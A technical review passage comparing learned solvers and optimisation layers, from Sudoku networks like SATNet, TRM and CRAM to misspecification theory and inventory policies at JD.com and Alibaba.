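ResNet18 fitted 10,000 Warcraft maps but failed on new ones. More maps, or more computation per map, might have helped. Researchers have tried both more data and more computation on Sudoku, in which the player completes a partly filled 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and each of the nine 3 × 3 boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. The puzzle has constraints but no costs, and there is nothing to forecast because the given digits determine the answer. Like the DC3 experiments, it therefore tests how well a network can relearn an optimiser.

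A solver that contains the rules needs no examples. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) wrote the rules into a simple search procedure by hand, and the procedure solved every test puzzle. Most Sudoku experiments withhold the rules even from models that contain a solver, so every model has to learn them from solved puzzles.

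### Solvers that learn the rules

Amos and Kolter started with 4 × 4 boards, using 9,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for testing. Their optimisation layer had a general form, with nonnegative variables and a set of linear equations whose coefficients it had to learn. The rules of Sudoku fit this form. For example, the four variables that indicate whether each cell in row 1 holds a 2 must add up to one. The layer learned most of the rules in three passes through the data and generalised to new puzzles much better than a ten-layer convolutional network, which overfitted. The convolutional network failed on new puzzles even though its training set probably contained every possible solution, since only 288 completed 4 × 4 grids exist.

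Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) report in *SATNet* that the same layer made little progress on full boards after several days of training. They built a layer around a different problem, maximum satisfiability, where the goal is to choose which statements are true so that as many clauses as possible hold. A clause might be "cell A is not 5 or cell B is not 5".

True and false don't have useful gradients, so SATNet represents each statement i by a vector vᵢ of length one. The statement's probability of being true is arccos(−vᵢ·t)/π, where t is a fixed direction that stands for truth. A vector along t gives a probability of 1, one at right angles gives 1/2, and one pointing the opposite way gives 0. The layer solves a puzzle by updating the unknown vectors in turn until they settle:

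vᵢ ← −gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖, where gᵢ is the sum of (sᵢ·sⱼ)vⱼ over all other statements j.

Training adjusts the vectors s, which serve as the clauses. If sᵢ·sⱼ is positive, statements i and j tend not to both be true. For example, when "cell A is 5" is true, "cell B is 5" tends to be false.

Wang and colleagues trained on 9,000 full boards and tested on 1,000. They repeated the experiment after scrambling the inputs and outputs the same way for every board, which left the logic intact but destroyed the layout of the grid. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

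| Model | Training puzzles | New puzzles | New puzzles, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 72.6 | 0.04 | 0 |
| The same, told which cells are blank | 91.4 | 15.1 | 0 |
| SATNet | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

Later results weakened this apparently strong evidence that a network needs a solver. *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet* (2023) reports 88.3% for SATNet on the same data. Wang and colleagues had also reported 63.2% accuracy on puzzles presented as images of handwritten digits. In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and Lipson (2023) found that this result relied on labels for the individual digits, and that accuracy without them was 0%.

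The convolutional network was also a weak baseline. Its filters combine neighbouring cells, whereas Sudoku's rules connect cells at opposite ends of a row. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) cites a recurrent Transformer from 2023 that solved all 1,000 test puzzles after training on the same 9,000. The Transformer contained no solver and applied a single layer 32 times in training and 64 times in testing. On this data set, a network that repeated its computation therefore did at least as well as the optimisation layer.

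### Passing messages between cells

Repeated computation had already worked with more data. *Recurrent Relational Networks* (2017) describes a network in which each cell of a Sudoku grid repeatedly exchanges messages with the cells that share its row, column or box. The researchers gave the network the connections between cells but not their meaning. Their data set had 216,000 puzzles, including 180,000 for training, according to *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

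On the hardest puzzles, with 17 digits given, the network solved 94.1% after 32 rounds of messages and 96.6% after 64. Easy puzzles, with 33 digits given, still needed about ten rounds. The extra rounds required no new training, so the network had learned a procedure that kept improving the answer when run longer.

A network can learn which cells interact without being given the list of connections. *Matrix Shuffle-Exchange Networks for Hard 2D Tasks* (2020) reports 96.6% on the same data for a network that received only the grid. The match with the earlier result is less close than it looks, because this figure covers puzzles of all difficulties and the earlier one covers only the hardest. Like the earlier network, this one worked by repeating the same steps.

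### Learning from a thousand puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), published in 2025 with a harder benchmark called Sudoku-Extreme, cut the number of training puzzles to 1,000. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) reports that Sudoku-Extreme contains about 3.83 million training puzzles and 423,000 test puzzles, rated by how often a conventional solver has to undo a guess. HRM trained on a sample of 1,000 and solved 55.0% of the test puzzles. A network of the same size that predicted the answer directly solved none.

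Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which had 5 million parameters instead of 27 million and solved 87.4%. TRM keeps the puzzle x, a current answer y and a set of working notes z. One improvement step goes as follows:

1. Update z six times, each time from x, y and the previous z.
2. Update y once from z.
3. Do all of this three times, passing gradients only through the last round.
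4. Compare y with the correct answer and adjust the network.

The model takes up to 16 such steps on a puzzle. The same two-layer network makes every update, so one step is equivalent to 42 layers and 16 steps are equivalent to 672. The table shows the results when Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one feature at a time.

| Version of TRM | Test puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4 |
| Four layers and half as many updates of z | 79.5 |
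| Self-attention instead of a layer fitted to a fixed grid | 74.7 |
| Two rounds with two updates of z each | 73.7 |
| A single state instead of y and z | 71.9 |
| Gradients through the last two updates only | 56.5 |

Doubling the number of layers made the model worse even though total computation hardly changed, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to overfitting. The third row shows how much the architecture matters on so little data. The version with a layer fitted to a fixed grid gained 12.7 points on Sudoku but solved none of the 30 × 30 mazes, while the version with self-attention solved 85.3% of them.

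The two-level hierarchy that gave HRM its name matters less. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), an ordinary recurrent Transformer of the same size reached 51.4% on 500 held-out puzzles. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail on a puzzle with a single blank cell, which anyone who knew the rules could fill in. They concluded that HRM guesses. They raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9% by giving it more and better guesses, using extra augmentation, altered inputs and several trained copies.

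### More data or more computation

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful ablations. Its model keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell, and a recurrent Transformer with 800,000 parameters estimates which ones to cross out. If that doesn't finish the puzzle, the program fills a random undecided cell with its most likely digit and runs the network again. When the network detects a contradiction, the program starts over.

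The designers supplied this search procedure but not the rules of Sudoku, so the network had to learn what counts as a contradiction. After 13 minutes of training on 1,000 puzzles, the model solved 99.988% of the test set within 1,000 rounds of search and 99.999% within 10,000.

Davis and colleagues then varied the network's depth, the length of training and the number of puzzles. Training computation in the table is relative to the last row.

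| Network | Training puzzles | Training computation | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, used once | 1,000 | 0.06 | 47.9 |
| 4 layers, used once | 1,000 | 1 | 89.1 |
| 4 layers, used once | 1,000 | 4 | 96.6 |
| 4 layers, used once | 3.8 million | 4 | 97.6 |
| 4 layers, used twice | 1,000 | 1 | 99.8 |
| 16 layers, used once | 1,000 | 1 | 99.7 |
| 16 layers, used once | 3.8 million | 4 | 99.8 |
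| 4 layers, used 16 times | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9 |

Longer training raised the shallow network's accuracy by almost 49 points, while 3,800 times as many puzzles added only one more. A separate 16-layer network did nearly as well as the one that repeats its layers, so accuracy depends on how many steps the network can compute in a row. Repeating layers provides these steps with a quarter of the parameters. A network with four wide layers and as many parameters as the 16-layer one solved only 61.5% of the puzzles, so extra width did not make up for having fewer layers.

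All these networks ran inside the same search procedure, which called them many times per puzzle. "Used once" therefore refers to a single call, and no row describes a network that must produce the whole answer in one pass.

### How augmentation multiplies the data

The figure of 1,000 puzzles is misleading in another way. Relabelling the digits of a Sudoku, so that every 1 becomes a 7 and so on, gives another valid Sudoku, and there are 362,880 ways to do it. Rotating and reflecting the grid multiplies this by eight. HRM and TRM trained on 1,000 shuffled copies of each puzzle, or a million boards in all. Davis and colleagues measured what the shuffling is worth:

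| Training puzzles | Shuffled in training | Shuffled in testing | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Yes | Yes | 99.99 |
| 1,000 | No | Yes | 96.5 |
| 1,000 | No | No | 31.6 |
| 3.8 million | No | Yes | 99.99 |

In the second row, the program relabels the puzzle at random before each call to the network and reverses the change afterwards, so the network gets many different views of the same position. Without this relabelling, a network trained on 1,000 unshuffled puzzles solved less than a third of new ones. Shuffling 1,000 puzzles worked about as well as collecting 3.8 million.

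Augmentation requires knowing which changes preserve the rules, so it gives the network part of what an optimiser would contain. It serves the same purpose as sharing one scoring function across all ten of the foundation's projects. *The Geometry of Logic* is an extreme case that uses only ten of the SATNet puzzles and rule-preserving variants of them for training. Its specialised model solved 86.6% of new puzzles, while an ordinary Transformer given the same variants solved 27.9%.

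A designer can also build the symmetry into the network. Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, so that relabelling the digits of a puzzle always relabels the answer to match. Their network trained only on 9 × 9 boards but could also handle 4 × 4, 16 × 16 and 25 × 25 boards, because it treats a new digit like any other. Earlier recurrent models couldn't extrapolate to other sizes.

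Most records of real decisions allow less of this rearranging. The foundation can shuffle the order of its ten projects, but a grid operator can't relabel Monday as Sunday or swap January's temperatures with July's. So the fact that networks learned Sudoku from 1,000 puzzles doesn't show that 1,000 days of demand records would be enough to learn scheduling.

### Memorising answers and learning rules

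A network can fit its training examples by storing the answers or by learning a rule that computes them. *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains how the amount of data affects which one a network does. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each additional answer stored requires larger weights, while a rule needs the same weights however many examples it covers.

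Suppose that storing one answer adds 1 unit of penalty and storing the rule adds 1,000. With 300 examples, storing every answer gives the smaller penalty, so training favours memorisation. With 5,000 examples, the rule gives the smaller penalty. The two penalties are equal at 1,000 examples, which is the critical size of the data set. Even above that size, a network often memorises first because memorisation is quicker to learn. The penalty then gradually shifts the network to the rule, and accuracy on new cases jumps long after accuracy on the training set has reached 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

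Varma and colleagues derived four new predictions from this theory and confirmed them in experiments. The two most striking concern the critical size. A network that has already learned the rule returns to memorising if training continues on a data set below the critical size. Near the critical size, a network can end up with a mixture of memorisation and the rule, and generalise only partly.

Power, Burda and colleagues, who named the effect in *Grokking* (2022), measured how strongly training time depends on the amount of data. Their network had to fill in a table of all 14,400 ways to combine two permutations of five objects. When it trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalisation by 40% to 50%. Close to the threshold, a little more data can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed.

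This theory would explain why shuffling works so well on Sudoku. A network has to store far more to memorise a million boards than a thousand, but the rule takes the same amount of storage for both. Repeated layers probably help by reducing the storage the rule needs, since the network stores one step instead of sixteen. But nobody has measured how much storage memorising or the rule takes for Sudoku.

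Longer training doesn't always teach a network the rule, either. The recurrent Transformer that reached 51.4% fell to 25.4% two epochs later. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained a single-state version of TRM that solved over 99% of its training puzzles but only 52.5% to 57.4% of new ones, despite the shuffling. They fixed this by reading the answer only from slowly changing averages of the network's state. With a few other changes, the simplified model beat TRM by 3.8 points.

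Davis and colleagues measured how performance changes with the amount of training data, which most comparisons of the two designs do not. They used Snowflake Sudoku, a variant played on hexagons in which every puzzle has its own layout. They compared three ways of using the same network: the full model with search, the same trained model answering in a single call without search, and direct prediction, in which the network was trained only to output the finished solution.

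| Training puzzles | With search (%) | Same model, single call (%) | Direct prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 95.5 | 88.9 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| 3,957 | 100 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

Direct prediction needs more data, as proponents of optimisation layers argue, but its failure rate drops quickly with more puzzles, from 11.1% to 2.4% to 0.7%. Even with four times as many puzzles, it still hadn't matched the full model. With 1,000 puzzles, more than half of the gap came from training the network on partly solved puzzles, and the rest came from search.

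The gap grew on puzzles larger than those in training. After training on puzzles with at most 36 cells, direct prediction solved 3.3% of 60-cell puzzles, while the full model solved 50.0%. In all these tests, the direct prediction network repeated its layers 16 times, trained on relabelled puzzles and received a list of which cells must differ, so a plainer network would probably have needed more examples.

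### A learned objective and a simple search

By late 2026, several small recurrent models solved over 99% of Sudoku-Extreme. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) returned to giving the network the connections between cells. One of its models had 16,000 parameters and trained in about ten minutes, while other recurrent models of that size solved fewer than 20% of the puzzles.

Hoover and colleagues then replaced the deep network with something close to an optimisation layer. Their model, CRAM, learns a cost for every combination of two cells and two digits. The total cost of a filled-in grid x, which they call its energy, is

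E(x) = Σ Kᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ Bᵢ(xᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of cells and the second over single cells. If K is 1 whenever two cells in the same row, column or box hold the same digit, and everything else is 0, a grid has zero energy exactly when it obeys the rules. To solve a puzzle, CRAM fills the blanks at random and changes one cell at a time to lower the energy, with some randomness to escape dead ends. It makes four independent attempts and stops when one reaches the energy level of the training solutions.

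Training skips this search. It goes through a solved grid cell by cell, adjusting the costs so that the correct digit becomes the most likely one given the other 80 cells. Each solved puzzle therefore provides 81 small training examples about the rules instead of one about the whole solution.

| Model | Solved (%) | Weights in use | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 54.6 | 27 million | 1.2 hours |
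| TRM | 85.7 | 5 million | 2.5 hours |
| Tiny Recursive Message Passing | 99.87 | 32,800 | 9 hours |
| CRAM | 99.996 | 7,700 | 0.04 seconds |
| CRAM with costs set by hand | 100 | 1 distinct value | None |

Hoover and colleagues also report that CRAM learned the costs from about a tenth as many puzzles as the recurrent networks needed. It learned something very close to the rules. It started with 263,000 adjustable costs and ended up using about 7,700, while the rules need 7,290. That is because 810 pairs of cells share a row, column or box, and each pair needs nine costs, one to rule out each repeated digit.

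CRAM does so well partly because its form suits Sudoku. It can express only costs on single cells and pairs of cells, and every Sudoku rule concerns a pair. Hoover and colleagues expect it to struggle on harder reasoning tasks and warn against judging reasoning methods by puzzles this easy. For constrained decisions, the result supports building in an optimiser even when nobody knows the constraints, as long as the designer can guess their general form.

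### Planning without a planner

Networks can also learn to plan without a built-in search procedure or example solutions. In the game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban by trial and error on 900,000 levels. The network applied its layers several times before each move. It solved more levels when the researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move, as one would expect if it used the time to plan.

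In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal state of such a network. They used simple linear classifiers to read from it where the agent would walk and in which direction it would push each box, many moves in advance. These plans became more accurate as the network repeated its computation. When the researchers altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match, so the network was using them.

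Training a network to play chess well without search can take billions of examples. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion training examples. They trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. It played by evaluating each legal move once and choosing the best, and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

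The larger networks overfitted when trained on only 10,000 games, but not on 100,000 or more. Even the largest network remained weaker than Stockfish. The method also still relied on search, because Stockfish searched ahead to evaluate each training example. The program that ran the network supplied the list of legal moves, so the network never had to learn that constraint.

These successes fit "The Bitter Lesson" because general networks learned what programmers used to build in, but training them required a simulator or an engine that could produce unlimited examples.

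### Language models

Language models have seen the rules of Sudoku many times in training, so they start with knowledge that the small networks lack. In April 2026, Davis and colleagues gave 200 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme to each of three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4. None of the models solved any of the puzzles. In October, the researchers tested three newer models on 50 puzzles of each type. The models could reason at length but had to return the finished grid themselves.

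| Model | Sudoku-Extreme (%) | Snowflake Sudoku (%) | 30 × 30 mazes (%) | Cost per Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54 | 100 | 26 | $1.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 100 | 26 | $1.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44 | 96 | 12 | $0.19 |

The improvement within six months is large, and the scores understate what these models can do. Claude Opus 5.5 hit its 100,000-token limit on 14 of the Sudokus, and technical errors ended 6 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 11 of GPT-6.1 Sol's. On the mazes, about a third of the answers had the wrong format, usually a row with 29 characters instead of 30. But many other answers broke a rule of Sudoku or took a longer path than necessary, so knowing the rules didn't guarantee a correct solution.

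The models wrote 19,000 to 51,000 tokens per Sudoku on average, and this intermediate work seems to be essential. Davis and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to write the solution immediately. It had about a thousand times as many parameters as their own network and trained on 1,000 puzzles without shuffling. It solved 98.6% of puzzles with one random blank, 55.9% with 16, 8.7% with 32, and none of the real puzzles, which have about 56. The model has to write the first digit before it has worked out any of the others, which won't work on a puzzle that requires long chains of deduction.

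A language model can also leave the search to a program, either by writing one or by stating the constraints for an existing solver. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) tested the second approach in *Logic-LM*. On five sets of logic problems, using a solver improved accuracy by an average of 39% over answering directly and 18% over reasoning in words. Language models now reason much better, so the advantage on problems of that difficulty is probably smaller. The advantage should still be large on Sudoku-Extreme, because a conventional solver can solve any 9 × 9 puzzle in a fraction of a second and follows every rule it is given.

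This arrangement is a predict-and-optimise model in which the language model supplies the problem and the solver supplies the decision. It needs no solved puzzles, but it depends on the problem statement. If the language model leaves out the rule about the 3 × 3 boxes, the solver will usually return a grid with correct rows and columns but wrong boxes, however long it runs.

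## What happens when the built-in optimisation model is wrong

The built-in structure of a predict-and-optimise model saves data only if it fits the problem. The predictor may be too simple to match how the unknown quantities depend on the features. The optimisation layer may contain the wrong costs or constraints, like a Sudoku solver with a missing rule. Or it may be unable to output the best decision, whatever predictions it receives.

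These are all forms of misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters matches the real relationship. They cause approximation error, not estimation error, though training on the task loss can compensate for some of them.

### Wrong costs and constraints

Suppose a shop's optimiser uses a cost of 3 for each unit of shortage and 1 for each unit of surplus, so it orders the 75% quantile of predicted demand. If a shortage really costs 9, because disappointed customers don't come back, the shop should order the 90% quantile. With two-stage training, even a perfect forecast leads to orders that are too small. Decision-focused training on the real costs can fix this, because the predictor learns to overestimate demand until the 75% quantile of its forecast equals the 90% quantile of real demand.

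A wrong constraint is harder to work around. If an engineer enters a ramp limit of 0.3 when the generators can manage 0.4, no forecast will make the optimiser use the full range. If the engineer enters 0.5, the optimiser may produce schedules that the generators can't follow, and the predictor can at best learn to make such schedules rare.

A direct policy network avoids errors in the cost formula only if it trains on the real costs. A designer often has only one cost formula and uses it in both the optimiser and the training loss. If that formula is wrong, the policy network and the optimisation layer both learn the wrong decision.

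Two-stage training can also get the costs wrong even when the formula and both forecasts are right. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2022) studies costs that multiply two unknown quantities, such as the number of deliveries and the time each one takes. Suppose it rains on half of all days. On rainy days a company makes 30 deliveries, and each takes 30 minutes from its city depot. On dry days it makes 10, and each takes 10 minutes. From a depot by the motorway, a delivery always takes 22 minutes.

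A forecast that ignores the weather gives an average of 20 deliveries a day at 20 minutes each from the city depot, or 400 minutes of driving, compared with 440 from the motorway depot. The city depot looks better, but driving from it actually takes 900 minutes on rainy days and 100 on dry ones, an average of 500. The motorway depot's actual average is 440, as forecast.

Cameron and colleagues prove that two-stage training can produce worse decisions than decision-focused training, by a factor that can grow without limit as the number of unknown quantities increases, even if each method's predictor is optimal for its own training loss. Two-stage training does equally well if the objective is linear in the unknown quantities, or if the unknown quantities that are multiplied together in the objective are independent given the features.

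They also simulated a company that opens one of 20 sites to serve 20 customers. Two-stage training did as well as decision-focused training when demand and travel time were uncorrelated, but fell further behind as the positive correlation grew. With a negative correlation, two-stage training also estimated costs wrongly but usually still picked the right site. Decision-focused training matched a benchmark that averaged the product of demand and travel time over past cases. That benchmark is a two-stage method with a better target, so a designer who notices the correlation can solve the problem without decision-focused training.

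### A layer that cannot hedge

Suppose a company needs one unit of a part and orders shares z₁ and z₂ from two suppliers, where z₁ + z₂ = 1 and neither share is negative. Exactly one supplier will fail to deliver, and each is equally likely to fail. A shortage of s units costs s². If the company orders everything from one supplier, the shortage is 0 or 1 and the average cost is ½. If it orders half from each, the shortage is always ½ and the cost is ¼, which is the lowest possible average.

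Suppose the optimisation layer has a linear objective:

minimise θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ subject to z₁ + z₂ = 1 and z ≥ 0.

Moving part of the order to the supplier with the lower θ always reduces the total, so the solution is (1, 0) if θ₁ is lower and (0, 1) if θ₂ is lower. If θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, every split has the same total, and the output depends on how the solver breaks ties. The model's average cost therefore stays at ½ whether it trains on a hundred examples or a million. Adding random noise to the scores doesn't help, because each order still goes to a single supplier even though the average decision becomes (½, ½).

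A wrong optimisation model does less damage when the features are informative. If the features show that supplier 1 will fail with probability p, the best order gives that supplier a share of 1 − p and costs p(1 − p) on average. The best order from a single supplier costs p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. At p = 0.8 these costs are 0.16 and 0.20, so limiting the layer to one supplier hardly matters, but at p = 0.5 they are 0.25 and 0.50. A direct policy network that ends in a softmax can output any of these splits and still satisfy the constraint.

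Schiffer and colleagues reply to part of this objection. In combinatorial-optimisation-augmented machine learning, their name for models with a discrete optimiser as a layer, the layer's inputs are "latent 'knobs'" that the network adjusts until the solver produces low-cost decisions. These inputs don't have to be estimates of real costs or demands. The shop's exaggerated demand forecast is an input of this kind.

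The reply is convincing for discrete decisions. If the company had to choose a single supplier, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be the only feasible decisions, and a suitable θ could make either one optimal, however complicated the real cost. The same is true of routes, tours and selections of projects, because each is a list of zeros and ones, and for any such list there are linear costs that make it the best choice.

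But the knobs only select among decisions that the layer can output, and no θ reliably produces (½, ½). The designer has to change the layer, for example by adding ½(z₁² + z₂²) to its objective. The solution is then

z₁ = ½ + (θ₂ − θ₁)/2,

cut off at 0 and 1, so every split is available. However, this layer just projects −θ onto the feasible set. It contains nothing about the cost of a shortage, which the network now has to learn through the task loss. The repair gives up some of the knowledge that was supposed to save data.

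The designer can keep that knowledge by predicting p and having the optimiser minimise the average cost, p z₁² + (1 − p) z₂². Donti and colleagues' models work like this, but the predictor must supply a probability distribution. Liu explains that nonlinear costs and uncertain constraints generally require the whole distribution, and that optimising over it can take too much computation. A single number is enough in special cases, such as a shop with one product, which needs only a quantile of demand. For shops with several products, Liu cites examples by Er and Liu in which no single demand forecast leads the optimiser to the best order, so decision-focused training can't fix the problem by choosing a better forecast. Cameron and colleagues likewise prove that decision-focused training can miss the best decision when the optimiser receives only point forecasts.

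### When the predictor has the right form

Most of the theory concerns predictors that may be too simple. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) starts with the favourable case, in which the predictor can represent the true average of y for every x. It assumes a linear cost, a known feasible set with flat sides, and n independent records that include the full y. It compares two-stage training by least squares with decision-focused training that minimises the exact cost of past decisions.

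Without further assumptions, their bounds on regret shrink at the same rate for both methods, roughly as 1/√n. The difference appears when they limit how often the choice is close. Let Δ(x) be the difference in expected cost between the best decision and the runner-up among the corners of the feasible set. They assume that

P(0 < Δ(x) ≤ δ) ≤ (cδ)^α

for some constant c and every positive δ. A larger α means fewer close choices, and α = 1 is typical when the average of y is linear in x. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds become:

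| Training | Bound on regret | With α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | n^(−(1+α)/2) | n^(−1) |
| Decision-focused | n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) | n^(−2/3) |

The two-stage bound also requires that a predictor with a small average error has a small error at almost every x, and the decision-focused bound requires that exact ties have zero probability. At these rates with α = 1, cutting regret to a tenth takes 10 times as many records with two-stage training and about 32 times as many with decision-focused training.

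A small example shows where the difference comes from. The decision z is chosen between −1 and 1 to minimise the expected value of yz. The feature x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and y is x plus normal noise with variance 1. The predictor has the form x − θ, so the only unknown is θ, whose correct value is 0. A wrong θ leads to a wrong decision only when x lies between 0 and θ, so the expected regret is θ²/2.

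Least squares estimates θ by averaging x − y over all the records, so its average regret is 1/(2n), or 0.005 with 100 records. Decision-focused training uses only the losses that the decisions would have incurred. Those decisions don't change as θ moves between two neighbouring values of x, so the training loss is the same for every θ in that gap. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 records, regret fell roughly as n^(−1.02) with two-stage training and n^(−0.67) with decision-focused training, close to the theory.

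Liu attributes this to turning predictions into decisions, which discards much of the information in the data. This helps fit what matters for the decision when the predictor can't fit everything, but it wastes data when the predictor could have.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, found the same ranking for nonlinear costs. They also included sample average approximation, which doesn't model y and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on past data. They assumed smooth costs, a unique best decision, no more model parameters than decision variables, and a large n.

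If the model can match the real distribution of y, the regret of all three methods shrinks as 1/n. Two-stage training has the lowest regret on average, followed by decision-focused training and then sample average approximation, although some of them can tie. The same order holds for the probability of exceeding any given level of regret. Two-stage training does best mainly because it uses maximum likelihood, which is the most precise way to estimate the parameters of a correct model in large samples.

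### When the predictor has the wrong form

If the model can't match the true distribution, the ranking of the methods reverses. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the regret of sample average approximation still falls to zero as n grows. The regret of decision-focused training approaches the lowest level that any setting of the model allows. Two-stage training approaches a regret at least as high, because the model that fits the data best doesn't always lead to the best decisions. The simple demand models in Donti and colleagues' inventory experiment followed this pattern.

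Real models usually fall between exactly right and badly wrong. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, compare the size of the model's error with the random error in the estimates, which shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the sample size. If the model's error is much smaller, two-stage training has the lowest regret and sample average approximation the highest. If it is much larger, the order reverses. If the two are similar, sample average approximation has the least bias and the most variance, two-stage training has the most bias and the least variance, and the best method depends on the problem.

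Collecting more records doesn't by itself make a company's model more accurate. Suppose the model's forecast of average demand is off by 5% of the standard deviation of demand. With 100 records, the random error in an estimated average is about 10% of the standard deviation, so the model's error matters little. With 10,000 records, the random error falls to 1% and the model's error dominates. The same model can therefore help a new shop with few records but lead to worse decisions at an established shop with many.

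Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) report in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that when the model is wrong, decision-focused training improves the two largest terms in the regret. Lan and colleagues show that some model errors barely affect the decision, such as those that closely resemble a change in the model's parameters.

Hu and colleagues tested both cases on shortest paths across a 5 × 5 grid with 40 roads. The travel costs were fifth-degree polynomials in five features, and the training sets ranged from 50 to 1,000 records. When the predictor had exactly the right form, two-stage training had lower regret than training on SPO+. When it was linear in the raw features, SPO+ did better, though its regret could still be high.

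Two-stage training did almost as well with a flexible kernel predictor as with the right formula, and it did better than SPO+ with the same predictor. If the predictor is at fault, a designer can often replace it and keep the optimiser and the simpler two-stage training.

The advantage of decision-focused training under misspecification also depends on the loss function used. Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, argue that many surrogate losses, including SPO+, assume that predictions can come close to the real costs, which isn't possible when the predictor is too simple. Their loss subtracts a small multiple of the real costs from the predicted costs and measures how much this lowers the minimum predicted total cost.

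For example, suppose two routes have predicted costs of 3 and 5 but real costs of 5 and 3. Subtracting a tenth of each real cost from the predicted cost leaves 2.5 and 4.7, so the lowest value falls from 3 to 2.5. Ten times that drop is 5, the real cost of the chosen route. Gupta and Huang prove that, with enough data and under mild assumptions, minimising this loss finds the best policy the predictor allows, even if the predictor has the wrong form. But the loss isn't convex, so training may not find its minimum.

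Training on both squared error and regret can also help. Wen et al. (2025), in *Performance and Interaction Assessment of Neural Network Architectures and Bivariate Smart Predict-Then-Optimize*, trained pairs of networks for two trading tasks and found that training only on regret didn't always give the lowest regret. Compared with training on squared error, training on regret mainly shifted the networks' constant terms and left the learned patterns much the same. Wen et al. recommend starting with squared error, especially for predictions that affect which decisions are feasible.

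### What this implies for direct policy networks

These results compare ways of training predict-and-optimise models. The one method without a model, sample average approximation, ignores the features in its basic form and makes the same decision every time, so it is not a direct policy network. To use features, the designer has to choose a family of rules that turn x into z, and that family may also be too simple. The guarantee that regret falls to zero therefore doesn't automatically apply to a direct network.

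A theorem by Hu and colleagues applies more directly to learners that pick a policy from a given family in which every decision is a corner of the feasible set. If all we know is that the family contains the best policy and that the limit on close choices holds, then for any such learner there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), the decision-focused rate in the table. This covers a direct policy network that outputs corners, even if it trains on the full y.

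The theory also covers decision-focused training, where the predictor and optimiser together define the family of policies. So in this theory, the faster rate comes from correct knowledge about y and training that uses that knowledge, not from the optimiser alone. The optimiser can still reduce the data needed by keeping the family small, since the lower bound rises with the family's Natarajan dimension.

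The theorem doesn't prove that a direct network would do worse than two-stage training on any particular problem. The problem that is hard for the direct network may be one where the predictor has the wrong form, and two-stage training loses its fast rate there too.

Hu and colleagues also ask why anyone would derive policies from a predictor that has the wrong form instead of choosing a family of policies directly. They suggest that an optimiser makes it easy to build reasonable policies that respect the constraints. A constraint-aware layer can do this too, so the case for the optimiser is weaker when the predictor is poor. Kotary and colleagues' portfolio experiment may be an example, since the direct networks led at the most complex feature maps.

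### Ordering stock at JD.com and Alibaba

Large online retailers have plenty of records but imperfect models of demand, so the theory suggests that direct policies should do relatively well there. *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* tests a direct policy network at the Chinese retailer JD.com. The network learns to imitate the decisions that would have been best in hindsight, so the researchers didn't have to assume a particular distribution for demand or delivery times.

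The end-to-end policy network outperformed conventional predict-and-optimise methods on JD.com's data. In a field experiment, it substantially reduced the costs of holding stock and running out, compared with JD.com's existing practice. But that practice wasn't a decision-focused model trained on the same records, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of leaving out the optimiser.

More recent systems bring back some inventory theory. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) penalises a policy during training when it violates properties that theorists have proved for optimal policies. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, build the theory into the policy itself and report on its use at Tmall, an Alibaba online marketplace.

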